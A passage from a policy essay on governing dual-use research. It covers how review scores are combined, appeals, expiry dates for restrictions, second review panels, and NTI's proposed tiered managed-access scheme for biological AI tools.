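|---|---|---|
| One rater's | 9 | 10 |
| Higher of two | 9.9 | 19 |
| Middle of three | 9.7 | 3 |
| Highest of five | 10 | 41 |

When two raters disagree, adding a third is therefore usually better than taking the higher score. Taking the highest score makes more sense when the scores describe different dangers. Allegheny County's tool uses the highest score among all the children in a report, because one child at serious risk is reason enough to investigate. A journal could do the same with a paper that describes several possible attacks.

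### Appeals, expiry dates and second panels

An ordinary appeals process can correct false alarms but not misses, because authors have a reason to appeal a restriction while hardly anyone has a reason to appeal a clearance. Each successful appeal may also encourage reviewers to be more lenient. To balance this, a journal could let any reviewer challenge a clearance before publication, and send the appeals body a random sample of cleared papers along with the restricted ones.

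Expiry dates prevent a floor from staying in force after the reasons for it have disappeared. But if a floor lapsed automatically, material could be released because officials neglected to review the floor, and that release could not be undone. The old floor should therefore stay in force until officials make a new decision. They can miss the deadline for that decision, as they did when replacing the US pathogen policy, so each extension should require a public explanation.

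Permission can also be temporary. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, which concerns AI models' answers to cybersecurity questions, suggests granting provisional access and reviewing how people use it. This works for a service the provider can switch off, but not for a published paper.

Sending the same case to two panels can reveal inconsistency without any data on misuse. If about 10% of five-person panels would vote to stop a project, as with iGEM's insect project, two independent panels would disagree about 19% of the time. A journal that sent 50 papers to two panels and found 10 disagreements could conclude that the true disagreement rate was probably between 11% and 33%.

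A second panel also reduces the chance that no member would stop a project, from 24% to about 6% for the insect project and from 51% to 26% for the psilocybin project. When two panels disagree, the journal could apply the stricter decision until a third panel reviews the case. Using two panels doubles the work, but using them on a sample of cases would be enough to show whether the procedure is consistent.

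### Managed access for biological AI tools

A floor that limits access is useful only if somebody can decide who gets access. During the H5N1 dispute, officials ruled out limited access because nobody could set up a system for it quickly. NTI proposes such a system for biological AI tools, with four risk levels and two ways to use a tool. People can either download the full model or send it requests online while it stays on the provider's computers.

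| Tool's risk level | Who can download it | Who can use it online |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Online use needs weaker checks than downloads because the provider can monitor requests and users can't remove the safeguards. To count as an identifiable, legitimate user, a person needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a suitable institution or group. To show a reason for access, they must also pass a firmer identity check, such as a video call, and provide evidence that they belong to the scientific community. If a project needs a high-risk download, the provider also checks the project's plans, for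 instance by looking at grant documents or contacting a colleague.

The risk level sets the minimum checks, so it works as a floor, but people still have to choose the level. NTI asks developers to consider how somebody might misuse each type of tool, and whether the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce unfamiliar designs or works across many organisms. A model that designs versions of one harmless gene-therapy virus to evade immunity is a level 3 example. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory data on their variants belongs at level 4.

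Many developers lack the expertise to make these distinctions, and a developer who wants a tool to spread widely has a reason to choose a low level. A second opinion from outside would help with both problems. In early 2026 NTI said it would next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

Deciding who counts as legitimate also takes judgement. Checks based on publications and well-known institutions favour established scientists over those at new or poorly funded organisations, especially in the Global South. One NTI interviewee therefore wanted a human rather than an automatic filter to assess the evidence. Another warned that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Even the simple checks at level 2 could be hard to maintain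 at a small laboratory with high staff turnover, so NTI wants funders to pay for shared platforms that can run the checks for many developers.
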